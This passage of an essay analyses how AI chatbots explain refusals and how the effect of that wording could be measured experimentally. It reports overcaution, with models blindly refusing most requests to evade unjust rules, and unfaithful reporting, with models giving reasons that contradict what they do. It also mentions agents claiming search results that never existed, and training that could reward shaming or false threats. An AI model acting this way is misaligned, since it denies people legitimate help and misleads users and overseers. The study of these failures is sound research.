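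An AI that attributes a refusal to company policy is being accurate, because the company wrote the rule and trained the model to follow it. Critics can still object that this shifts responsibility, as an official does by blaming the system. But if a developer bans a topic to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity, a moral explanation would be less honest, because it would present a business decision as a matter of conscience.

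The right to challenge a rule is less useful if the user can't read the rule, and OpenAI and Anthropic might not publish all of their guidance. A worse problem is that the rule may be bad.

### Rules that don't deserve obedience

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models can tell good rules from bad ones. It defines blind refusal as a model's refusal to help someone break a rule, whether or not the rule is defensible.

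They had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,290 requests for help with getting around a rule. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, including national governments, schools, landlords and clubs. In a control group the rule was fair, so a model should refuse. In the other cases, there was one of four problems:

- Whoever imposed the rule had no right to do so.
- The rule itself was arbitrary, obsolete or unfair.
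- The authority applied a reasonable rule unfairly, for example by changing it retroactively.
- The user had a compelling reason for an exception.

Automated checks removed cases where a reasonable person could defend the rule, or where the user's method, such as forgery, gave the model a separate reason to refuse. The researchers then sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, and GPT-5.4 sorted the replies.

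The models gave usable help with 24.6% of the requests about bad rules and 4.2% of those about fair ones. The researchers counted the other 75.4% of replies about bad rules as refusals, even if a reply offered sympathy or suggested a formal complaint. A tenant who gets good advice on appealing an unfair charge might not call that a refusal.

Danger only partly explains the refusals. More than half of the requests about bad rules required risky knowledge, such as how to get past a security system. Models still refused 59.6% of the rest.

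Grok 4 helped with 58% of requests to evade bad rules, the highest rate of any model, but it also helped with a third of requests to evade fair ones. The five GPT-5.4 configurations helped with only 8% to 11% of requests to evade bad rules. Pattison and colleagues consider Claude and Gemini the best at examining whether a rule was legitimate, but no model reliably helped people evade bad rules while refusing to help them evade fair ones.

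These figures may make the models look worse than they are, because every fact about the rule came from the person who wanted to break it. The study stipulated that those facts were true. A real landlord might dispute the tenant's account, so a model that hears only from the tenant has some reason to suggest official channels first. This defence is weaker when no official channel would help, as in the case of a journalist living under authoritarian censorship.

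The study's results undermine the idea that citing a rule is neutral. If a lease discriminates against families, a chatbot that answers "that would break your lease" in effect sides with the landlord. But the study doesn't show that citing policy makes blind refusal worse, because the researchers didn't sort refusals by the reason given. The rules also belonged to third parties rather than AI companies.

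In *Blind Refusal*, a Philosophy of Computing newsletter about the study, Pattison and Lazar argue that developers should train models to judge which rules deserve to be taken seriously, since nobody can specify the right response to every case in advance. That would give up some of the predictability that makes rules attractive. A determined user could also make up a story about an unjust landlord as easily as one about a dead husband. But if, as the researchers expect, users take these questions to chatbots instead of public forums, a model's mistakes will matter more because people will have fewer other places to find advice.

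### Warning of the law

If the spouse doesn't realise that reading a partner's messages can be a crime, withholding that information doesn't help them.

The law varies by country, and the model often has no information about where the user lives. It can write "in many countries", which is honest but tells the user little about their own case. The model may also get the law wrong. If it overstates what the law forbids, a widow may give up a lawful way to recover her husband's messages, and she would have no reason to suspect a mistake. The model can reduce this risk by stating what is uncertain and suggesting who could answer, such as a lawyer or the company that runs the account.

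A law can also be unjust. The Associated Press reported on a study's warning that chatbots could extend the reach of censorship (*AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech*, 2026). It would be useful for a chatbot to tell a journalist that publishing an article could lead to prison, but wrong to treat that danger as proof that the article shouldn't be published.

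### Would anyone call the police?

A legal warning can be accurate about the law and still mislead people about their chances of getting caught. How honest it is depends on what AI companies do with users' conversations.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes how software scans conversations for signs of danger and trained staff read what it flags. Staff can close the account, and the user can appeal. If staff find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police, even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a weapon and a time.

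On 30 October, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or about two a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, and Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that it gave no baseline. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether referrals are rising or what share of alarming conversations leads to one.

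Reports about child abuse are far more common. According to its *Trust & transparency* page, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects them. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content in the second half of 2025.

ChatGPT is also getting a deterrent message for this offence. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced interventions that interrupt users and point them towards help. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the warning explains the consequences, and OpenAI deletes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated attempts can lead to a ban or a report to the authorities. Unlike most threats in refusals, this warning comes with an immediate penalty.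 Caoilte Ó Ciardha, who led the study of warnings on the search engine Ahmia, was one of the advisers.

Anthropic's rules leave more room for judgement. When a government asks for a user's data, Anthropic requires a valid legal order, except in an emergency that could cause imminent physical harm or death. It can also go to the police without a request. Its privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, says it may share data if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. *Anthropic's new privacy policy*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, lists further grounds, including the detection of fraud "or other illegal activity", which, as worded, could cover the jealous spouse.

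The known cases are much more serious. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a man who told Claude in August that he had bought a rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police a few days later. The man said he had been joking, and by early September nobody had charged him. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late September a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Software flagged the messages, Anthropic staff passed them on, and deputies arrested her on a felony charge. She later said she used AI like a diary. According to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*, a third report, this time to the FBI, led to a visit by police in South Korea, who found no dangerous materials.

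Brinsa doesn't think Anthropic should have kept quiet about the first two, but criticises it for not publishing the threshold for calling the police. Without a published threshold, a model can't accurately tell users how likely a report is. The model also shouldn't write "I will report you", because the company's staff made that decision in these cases.

| Possible warning to the spouse | Is it honest? |
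|---|---|
| "Reading someone's messages without consent is a crime in many countries." | Yes, if the model adds that the details vary |
| "You could lose your account if you keep trying to get around this." | Yes, on ChatGPT |
| "Staff may read this conversation." | Yes, for example if software flags it |
| "The company may report you to the police." | Misleading, since the known reports concern violence and child abuse |
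| "The police are watching this chat." | No, nothing in either company's published policies supports it |

Even a true warning might stop people from confiding violent thoughts if it tells them that staff may read their chats, and some of them are people whom the chatbot could have persuaded to get help.

### Is the stated reason the real one?

A reason can be true without being why the model refused. "It would invade your partner's privacy" is true whatever went on inside the model, but "I'm refusing because it would invade your partner's privacy" is also a claim about what caused the refusal, which the model may be unable to check. The first wording doesn't fully solve the problem, because people who hear a reason alongside a refusal will assume the two are connected.

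*Rethinking Harmless Refusals When Fine-Tuning Foundation Models* (Pop, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that a model's written reasons can contradict what it does. The researchers had four versions of GPT-4 play roles such as an estate agent, and included a message that encouraged misconduct. In one case, the model wrote that the law required it to ignore a client's race, then discriminated anyway. When the researchers replaced race with a preference for coffee or tea, the models still discriminated, but their written reasoning matched what they did.

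One unusual argument for moralising is that a rebuke might make the model itself less likely to give in later, whatever its effect on the user. In some conversations in the same study, the researchers inserted a fixed reply to the unethical request, either a polite refusal or a moral rebuttal. After the rebuttal, three of the four models stopped misbehaving altogether, while polite refusals were much less effective. These models are long out of date, though, and current ones may not behave the same way.

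Newer research also gives reason to doubt the explanations models give for refusing. Pattison and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhao and others, which found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse. A model could therefore refuse because a request resembles ones it refused in training, for example, and still cite harm as the reason.

The data on blind refusal support this. GPT-5.4 classified 57.5% of replies about bad rules as examining whether the rule deserved obedience, although human reviewers thought it counted too generously. The researchers report that models helped in about 26% of cases where they examined the rule and about 23% where they didn't. What the models wrote about the rule's legitimacy therefore had little connection with whether they helped. The figures combine very different models, so the connection could be stronger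 within a single model.

Users can test a stated reason by changing the fact it depends on. Suppose the spouse replies, "My partner said it's fine." If privacy was the real reason, the model should either help or explain that it can't confirm the permission. If it switches to policy, and then to the law, the spouse will reasonably conclude that privacy was a pretext. Developers can run the same test on thousands of prompts and check whether the refusals go away. This would show which explanations they can honestly let a model give, even if the model has no insight into its own workings.

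### When choosing a reason becomes manipulation

A developer who found that one appeal stopped more people than the others might be tempted to use it everywhere. Choosing among true reasons isn't manipulation in itself. A doctor may talk about a smoker's children instead of his lungs, because the children are what the smoker cares about.

A message becomes manipulative when it works by getting around the user's judgement. Exaggerated threats and shame aimed at a personal weakness both do this. If the spouse mentioned last week that their father had walked out on the family, "You're about to drive away someone else you love" might be very effective, but it would be cruel.

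A useful test is whether the appeal would still work if the user knew why the developer had chosen it. A spouse who learned that chatbots mention privacy because it makes people reconsider could still think privacy matters, but would stop believing a hint about police surveillance after learning that chatbots use it because it frightens people.

A model can learn to manipulate users without anyone intending it. If a developer trains it to minimise the number of users who try again after a refusal, the training rewards anything that achieves this, including shame and false threats. The political experiments in which more persuasive chatbots became less accurate show that the danger is real. A developer could guard against it by first deciding which statements are true and fair, then using the measurements only to choose among those.

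Although many people would accept a lie that prevented a murder, a model would tell the same lie to everyone who typed something similar, and most of them would be planning nothing. Once users learned that the model made false threats, they would also stop believing its true warnings.

### A thousand refused users

Suppose a chatbot refuses 1,000 users, 50 of whom mean harm. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The developer can use a polite refusal or a rebuke such as "You should be ashamed of asking." The rebuke stops five more of the 50, but it also insults the 950 who don't mean harm.

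Count one undeserved rebuke as one unit of harm, and let H be the harm of one prevented act in the same units. Ignoring the feelings of the 50, the rebuke does more good than harm if

5 × H > 950, or H > 190

so preventing one act has to be worth more than 190 insults to innocent people.

| Act | Harm of one act (H) | Harm prevented | Cost to the 950 | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a rude anonymous message | 20 | 100 | 950 | No |
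| Reading a partner's messages | 200 | 1,000 | 950 | Barely |
| Stealing someone's savings | 5,000 | 25,000 | 950 | Yes |
| Killing someone | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 950 | Yes |

The result for the partner's messages could easily change. If the rebuke also made 19 innocent users, such as the widow, give up on something worth 50 units to each, the total loss would double to 1,900 and H would have to exceed 380. If it also provoked two users who would otherwise have stopped into going ahead, it would prevent only three acts on balance, and the threshold for H would rise further.

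If the developer could give a moral reason without scolding, the rebuke should also be compared with that, not with a polite refusal. Suppose that "It would invade their privacy" stops four of the 50 and hurts a tenth as much as the rebuke, for a total harm of 95. The rebuke then stops one more person but adds 855 to the harm. That is far too much to stop one spouse from reading some messages, but still worth it to protect someone's savings.

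The severity of the harm has to be weighed against the number of innocent people rebuked, because nearly everyone who asks about something terrible may be innocent. If one in 1,000 people who ask about a poison plans to use it, and a rebuke stops one in ten of those, the chatbot has to insult 9,990 innocent people for each poisoning it prevents. That is still worthwhile if H is a million, but it wouldn't be for a theft at 5,000 units if would-be thieves were just as rare among the people asking.

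Adding up units also leaves out how the insults are distributed. The 950 insults might reach 950 people once each, or 95 people ten times each, such as nurses who ask about overdoses and novelists who write about crime. In the second case, those 95 people would suffer nearly all the harm done in deterring somebody else. A developer should therefore find out who gets refused by mistake before making its refusals harsher.

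## How could the effect of a refusal's wording be measured?

A company that runs a chatbot could randomly vary the reason given in its refusals, keep everything else the same and record what users do next. A widely used chatbot refuses enough people for such an experiment in a few days. The company would have difficulty finding out what users do after they leave the chat.

### Changing only the reason

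Each user is randomly assigned to one of four groups and stays in it. Every refusal opens with "I can't help with that." The next sentence depends on the group, and the refusal ends with an offer of other help that is the same in every group. The jealous spouse, for example, always gets an offer to help plan a conversation with the partner.

| Group | Second sentence of the refusal |
|---|---|
| No reason | "This answer applies to everything you asked for in your last message." |
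| Harm | "It would take away your partner's privacy, and could hurt them badly." |
| Rule | "The company's usage policy doesn't allow help with reading other people's messages." |
| Legal | "Reading other people's messages without their consent is illegal in many countries." |

All four sentences are 12 words long, and the one without a reason uses filler to reach that length. The experiment should cover only requests for which all three reasons are true. Erotica is legal in most places, for example, so an honest chatbot couldn't give the legal reason for refusing it. If erotica appeared only in the other groups, the groups would differ in topic as well as in reason.

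The chatbot has to decide whether to refuse before it receives the user's group assignment. A model instructed to cite the law might refuse more requests that sound illegal, and the refused users in the legal group would then differ from those in the other groups. The system should therefore make and record the decision in one step and add the sentence giving the reason in a later step. The company can check this by comparing the share of users refused in each group, which should be nearly equal.

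Retries can also distort the results. Deshmukh and colleagues found that users who sent a refused story prompt again got past the refusal about 36% of the time. Among people who retried in both the old conversation and a new one, resending worked 7% of the time in the old one and 28% in the new one. If one reason for refusing led more users to start a new conversation, more of them would get the content by luck and have no need to keep trying. The chatbot should therefore treat near-identical requests as consistently as possible during the experiment.

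Some users who are refused without a reason will ask for one, and the chatbot should answer honestly. The company should still count them in their original group, since the experiment compares how refusals begin.

### Review and consent

Testing whether to refuse at all is much harder to justify than testing the wording. As Kireyev points out, a company would have to answer risky requests on purpose, and a business that rents its model from another company can't adjust when the model refuses. When only the wording varies, nobody gets harmful content that they wouldn't have got anyway. Businesses that rent their models can often control the wording, so many of them could run the experiment themselves.

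The experiment still needs independent ethical review, since a sentence about crime could frighten someone like the widow. The company should exclude children, people who mention suicide or self-harm, and anyone who seems about to attack somebody. These people should get the best available reply instead of a randomly assigned one. The reviewers should be able to stop a group early if serious complaints are much more common in it than in the others.

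Asking every user for consent would probably spoil the results. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited 7,393 Reddit users to talk to a chatbot about how they behave online, and only 12% agreed. People planning something harmful are presumably even less likely to join a study of refusals. One compromise is to tell all users that the company tests different wordings and let them opt out, then ask for specific consent before collecting anything beyond the chatbot's ordinary logs.

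### What to count

The easiest outcomes to record are the least valuable.

| Outcome | What counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention in the session | The user resends, rewords or disguises the request, or asks for a new reply to it, before a 30-minute break | Chat logs |
| Repeats within 30 days | The user makes a request with the same aim after that session | Account logs |
| Displacement | The user takes the request to another chatbot or website | Volunteers' browsers, surveys |
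| Later harm | The user does what the refusal was meant to prevent | Surveys, records of offences |
| Cost to misread users | Someone with a harmless aim gives up, feels accused or loses time | Logs, surveys, human judgement |

A count of circumvention in the session has to include retries made in new conversations or with empty messages, because many users retry that way. Asking why the chatbot refused or accepting the other help it offers doesn't count. A language model can label the messages if it is given the original request but not the refusal, whose wording might bias its labels. Two people should then label a random sample from each group without seeing the model's labels, with a third settling disagreements. Deshmukh and colleagues checked their labels this way on samples of 100 prompts. An experiment looking for small differences needs a sample of several hundred per group, since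 only about 20 of every 100 users may have tried again.

Labelling errors can make the effect of a refusal's wording look smaller and harder to detect. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used a model to detect messages in which users dispute a chatbot's reply, and the model caught only about 45% of the disagreements in a public test set. Suppose a better labeller catches 80% of circumvention attempts and wrongly flags 5% of other users. If the share of users attempting circumvention fell from 20% to 15%, the measured share would fall from 20% to only about 16%, and detecting the change would take nearly twice as many users as with perfect labels.

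Errors that affect one group more than the others are worse, because they can make the groups appear to differ when they don't. A harm appeal prompts replies such as "she's the one who's cheating", which a labeller could classify as an argument or as another attempt. The researchers should decide how to classify such replies before they see any results.

Software can find possible repeats within 30 days by searching for later requests with similar wording, and the same labelling process can decide whether the aim is the same. Accounts identify people better than internet addresses do. In the public logs, Deshmukh and colleagues found near-identical prompts from different addresses and had to merge those that probably belonged to one person. But account records can also miss repeats if a user logs out or opens a second account.

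The chatbot's own logs don't show displacement, but a browser extension could record it for volunteers. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) followed 45 frequent chatbot users for two weeks in a similar way. Its extension sent each exchange to a second model, which flagged problems such as flattery and overconfidence. Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of the risks, but the study found no clear change in their behaviour, which is a good reason not to rely on self-reports.

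An extension would miss phone apps and models that run outside the browser, and someone planning harm could pause it. It would also need a huge panel. If 10% of refused users normally go elsewhere and a better reason would reduce this to 7%, the four groups would need about 5,400 refused users in total. The company would have to recruit about 108,000 volunteers if one in 20 got a suitable refusal during the study.

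**Later harm.** A survey could ask the spouse whether they read the messages, but many people would lie. To protect people who admit it, the survey could have each person flip a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads and tell the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" then doesn't reveal whether that person read the messages. About half of all answers are "yes" because of the coin, so if 60% of people say "yes", the estimated rate is (60 − 50) ÷ 50, or 20%. The coin also adds noise, so detecting a fall from 20% to 15% would take about 6,100 answers per group instead of 900.

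Some harmful acts leave records. A company that runs both a chatbot and an online game could check whether players who asked the chatbot how to cheat were later caught cheating. But serious harm is rare. If 1% of refused users caused such harm and a better reason reduced that to 0.8%, the experiment would need about 35,000 users per group, even with perfect records.

**Harm to misread users.** People who don't know which refusal wording each user received should sort the requests into probably harmless, unclear and probably harmful. They should judge only what the user wrote before the refusal, because the reason it gives can change what users say about themselves. For example, more people will claim to have consent after a refusal that mentions it. For a harmless request such as the widow's, the study should measure whether she ends up with a lawful way to recover the messages, rather than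 count her retries.

### How many users it takes

The number of users each group needs is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of users who try again in the two groups. The number z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The number z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size.

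For a fall from 20% to 15%, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.1275 = 0.2875. Dividing by 0.05², or 0.0025, gives 115. Multiplying by (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85, gives roughly 900 users per group.

That is enough to compare two groups, but four groups allow six comparisons. Testing each at the 5% level would give at least one false positive about a fifth of the time. The simplest remedy is to divide 5% by six and test each comparison at 0.83%, which raises z₁ to 2.64.

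| Share who try again | Users per group, one comparison | Users per group, six comparisons | Total for four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% falls to 15% | 900 | 1,400 | 5,600 |
| 20% falls to 18% | 6,000 | 9,300 | 37,000 |
| 20% falls to 19% | 25,000 | 38,000 | 152,000 |

A company should plan for a fall of two points or less. In the story logs, refusals seemed to add only about 9 points to the share of prompts that users sent again, so a five-point fall would remove more than half of that increase. Many users have also already decided whether to try again. If one refused user in five is undecided, and a good reason cuts the share of these users who try again from 20% to 10%, the overall rate falls by only two points, to 18%.

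Recruiting 37,000 users shouldn't be hard for a large company. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day and gave a suitable refusal in one of every 10,000, it would reach that number in four days, assuming each refusal went to a different person.

The analysis should count people rather than refusals, because a few persistent users can produce thousands of refusals. In Kireyev's data on GPT-3.5-turbo, allowing for repeat users made the margin of error 6.55 times as wide, so nearly 30,000 conversations contained about as much information as 700 from separate people.

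### Misleading results

A fair comparison of two refusal wordings includes everyone who was refused, even those who never wrote again, because counting only the users who write back can reverse the result. Suppose a chatbot refuses 1,000 people with each wording. After a bare refusal, 100 write back and 70 of them try again. After an appeal to harm, 200 write back and 120 of them try again. Among those who write back, the harm appeal looks better, because 60% try again rather than 70%. But it is worse among everyone refused, with 12% trying again rather than 7%. Such a reversal could easily happen in practice, since Huang found that users left somewhat more often after a chatbot challenged them than after it agreed with them.

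Retries may also fall because users take their requests elsewhere. Suppose citing legal consequences reduces the number of users who try again from 200 to 150 in every 1,000, but 40 more per 1,000 than in the other groups don't return for a month. If all 40 took their requests elsewhere, only 10 people gave up. The company should report that between 10 and 50 gave up, unless it has better evidence about where the 40 went.

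The effect of a refusal's wording can fade as the novelty wears off. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, explanations didn't help when refusals were frequent, even within a single sitting. A refusal experiment should therefore run for several months. The company should compare the groups month by month rather than by how many refusals each user has had, because a wording that encourages retries also produces more refusals.

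Tone is the hardest thing to hold constant. Two sentences with the same number of words can still differ in how polite, clear or threatening they are. Testing only one sentence for each kind of reason is also unreliable, because a harm appeal might fail only because that sentence was weak. The company could write ten versions of each reason, have people rate them for anger and threat, and choose sets with similar ratings. But it probably can't remove all the threat from a legal appeal, or all the blame from a harm appeal, without changing the kind of reason being given.

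### Cheaper methods

Only an AI company or a business with a busy chatbot can run the full experiment. Other researchers have several options.

| Method | What it could show | What it couldn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing reasons in existing logs | What real users do in the chat after each kind of reason | Whether the reason caused it, if tone and length differ too |
| A decoy chatbot that advertises forbidden help | Whether people who want that help go on after a random reason | Whether they go elsewhere, or how users of ordinary chatbots react |
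| Paying people to do a tempting task | Retries, displacement and the final act, all for the same person | How people behave when they want something badly and think nobody is watching |
| Asking people what would deter them | Which wordings seem clear, insulting or believable | What would deter them |

Kireyev's method for existing logs could compare the reasons models give for refusing, as well as refusals themselves, because a model may cite harm on one occasion and policy on another for the same prompt. Labeling is also cheap, at about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. But models rarely cite policy. If they all did so at GPT-5.3's rate of 3%, the main data would include only about 670 refusals that appeal to rules, spread over a dozen models. Refusals that give different reasons also differ in their rebukes, apologies and offers of help, so the method would have to separate the effects of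 these from the effect of the reason.

Australian researchers used fake websites to test warnings, and a decoy chatbot could test refusals in a similar way. Both methods deceive people who haven't agreed to take part, and a chatbot also invites them to write about themselves.

The paid task deserves more attention. Researchers could pay people to solve puzzles and give them a chatbot that has the answers but refuses to reveal them. A second chatbot without that rule would be open in another tab, and every answer obtained by cheating would take a dollar from another participant's bonus. Software could then record who retries, who switches chatbots and who eventually cheats, while company logs can't provide all three.

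Cheating at a puzzle isn't a crime, so such a task can't test an appeal to the law. The closest substitute would be a warning that participants could lose their pay. The temptation to cheat also has to be stronger than in the repeat of the Ten Commandments experiment, where hardly anyone cheated. Researchers should therefore run a small trial to check that a fair number of participants cheat when nothing discourages them.

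Surveys are useful for ruling out bad wordings but not for choosing the best one. In the trial by Ó Ciardha and colleagues, the messages about distress did worst, although people had expected them to do well.

### Simulated users

The cheapest method would be to have language models play the users, and the models would react to wording. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested seven AI agents that answered questions with the help of a search tool. The researchers removed the passages that contained the answers, so the right response was usually to admit not knowing. In the normal version, the tool still returned irrelevant passages. In the other versions, it refused in one of several ways or attached a warning to the passages.

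The table shows how often two of the agents admitted not knowing, averaged over two sets of questions.

| What the tool returned | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages | 14% | 28% |
| The same passages with a warning of low confidence | 18% | 29% |
| An empty list | 91% | 49% |
| A bare code for "no result" | 90% | 50% |
| The code and an explanation | 94% | 57% |
| The code, an explanation and advice to search again or answer "unknown" | 97% | 81% |

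One sentence of advice added 23 percentage points for Haiku, but wording had little effect on other agents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered that they didn't know about 1% of the time with the ordinary tool and 3% with the explained refusal, because they mostly answered from memory. Search-R1, a smaller model trained to search, often claimed to have found information that the tool had never returned.

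These results are a reason not to use agents as stand-ins for people. The effect of wording ranged from almost none to enormous, depending on the model. The tool also reported that information was missing, rather than that the agent shouldn't have it, and the agents, unlike the jealous spouse, had no plan that they would be sorry to give up. Automated programs that use a chatbot may react to refusals as these agents did, so a company should analyse them separately from people.

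Models that play people convincingly can still react to the wrong things. Huang took real conversations in which ChatGPT had challenged or endorsed a user's belief, then had models write the user's next message. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. For a simulator based on GPT-6, the figure was 27.1% in both cases, so an experiment with that simulator would have found that challenging people makes no difference. Simulators based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did respond to challenges, but they pushed back far more often than people did.

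The GPT-6 simulator responded mainly to whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot challenged it, the simulator pushed back 21% of the time if another model judged the challenge correct and 49% of the time if not. Real users pushed back 19% and 24% of the time, respectively. A simulated spouse might accept a legal appeal because it is accurate, while a real one might still get annoyed.

Simulated users also tend to be too cooperative and to lack realistic frustration, which is a large part of what a refusal experiment needs to capture. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found this when it compared 31 simulators with 451 people.

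Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Illusion of Intervention* why random assignment doesn't solve this. A real person's past stays the same whatever a chatbot writes, but a model fills in the missing details of its character as it goes along, so the wording can change who the character is. Suppose two simulated spouses start with the same description. The one who reads a legal appeal might become someone who has been in trouble before, and the one who reads a harm appeal might become someone with a guilty conscience, so the experiment would compare different people as well as different wordings.

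Lin and colleagues suggest checking for this by asking about something the wording can't affect, such as how long the couple have been together. If 60% of simulated spouses in the legal group say more than five years but only 40% in the harm group do, the groups differ in more than the refusal's wording. Adding relevant details to the initial description can reduce such differences but may not remove them.

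Making simulated users more lifelike doesn't reliably help either. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) reports that the realism of simulated answers is only weakly related to how well they predict the effect of a change, and that more realism can make the predictions worse. Researchers can test a simulator against past experiments with people, but *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that they can't verify it for a truly new treatment. Changing only the reason given in a refusal is such a treatment. Simulated users are still useful for finding faults in the software and the labels before real users see any refusals.

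### Measuring the effect of a moral conversation

To test moral dialogue, a company could add a fifth group that gets the harm appeal and an invitation to talk about the plan. It should compare everyone who got the invitation, whether or not they accepted it, with everyone who got the harm appeal alone, because those who accept are probably more open to persuasion to begin with.

Retries are a poor measure of a moral conversation, which is supposed to affect what people think and do later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured later judgement. Its 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and others with a chatbot that avoided the moral question.

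When the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating on a nine-point scale fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 about two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings hardly changed for the acts that participants had discussed with the other chatbot.

However, the chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was high and for strictness when it was low. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate the same thing again, which would look like persuasion. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but choosing at random which way the chatbot argued would have avoided the problem. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) used a similar schedule, with a baseline measurement, a discussion of 20 dilemmas a week later and a final measurement two weeks after that. Both studies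 measured judgements, so neither shows whether anybody behaved differently.

Foote and colleagues measured behaviour among Reddit users who had recently had a toxic comment removed. Of the 893 who agreed to take part, some talked to one of five chatbots and a control group talked to none. The researchers then compared each person's comments in the four weeks before the removal with those in the four weeks after.

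None of the five chatbots made a statistically significant difference to toxic behaviour compared with the control group, even though many of the conversations went well. With the two chatbots that asked open questions about online behaviour, 34% of conversations included some self-reflection and 11% some hostility. Several users thanked the chatbot or promised to do better. Judging the chatbots by their transcripts would therefore have greatly overestimated their effect. The conversations were short, typically with three messages from each side, and the models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a longer conversation with a current model might do better.

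A refusal experiment could combine both kinds of measurement. The company can't ask for moral ratings beforehand, because it doesn't know which users the chatbot will refuse, but random assignment makes the groups similar enough to compare afterwards. Two weeks after the refusal, the company could survey users on how wrong it is to read a partner's messages, mixing that question with a dozen unrelated ones to hide the survey's purpose.

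The coin method can measure behaviour in real users. With paid participants, researchers could create an actual temptation by inviting them back for a seemingly unrelated task on a computer where somebody else appears to have left their private messages open. (The researchers would have written the messages, and would explain this afterwards.) If people who had discussed snooping with a chatbot now rate it as worse but read the messages just as often, the conversation has changed their opinion but not their behaviour.
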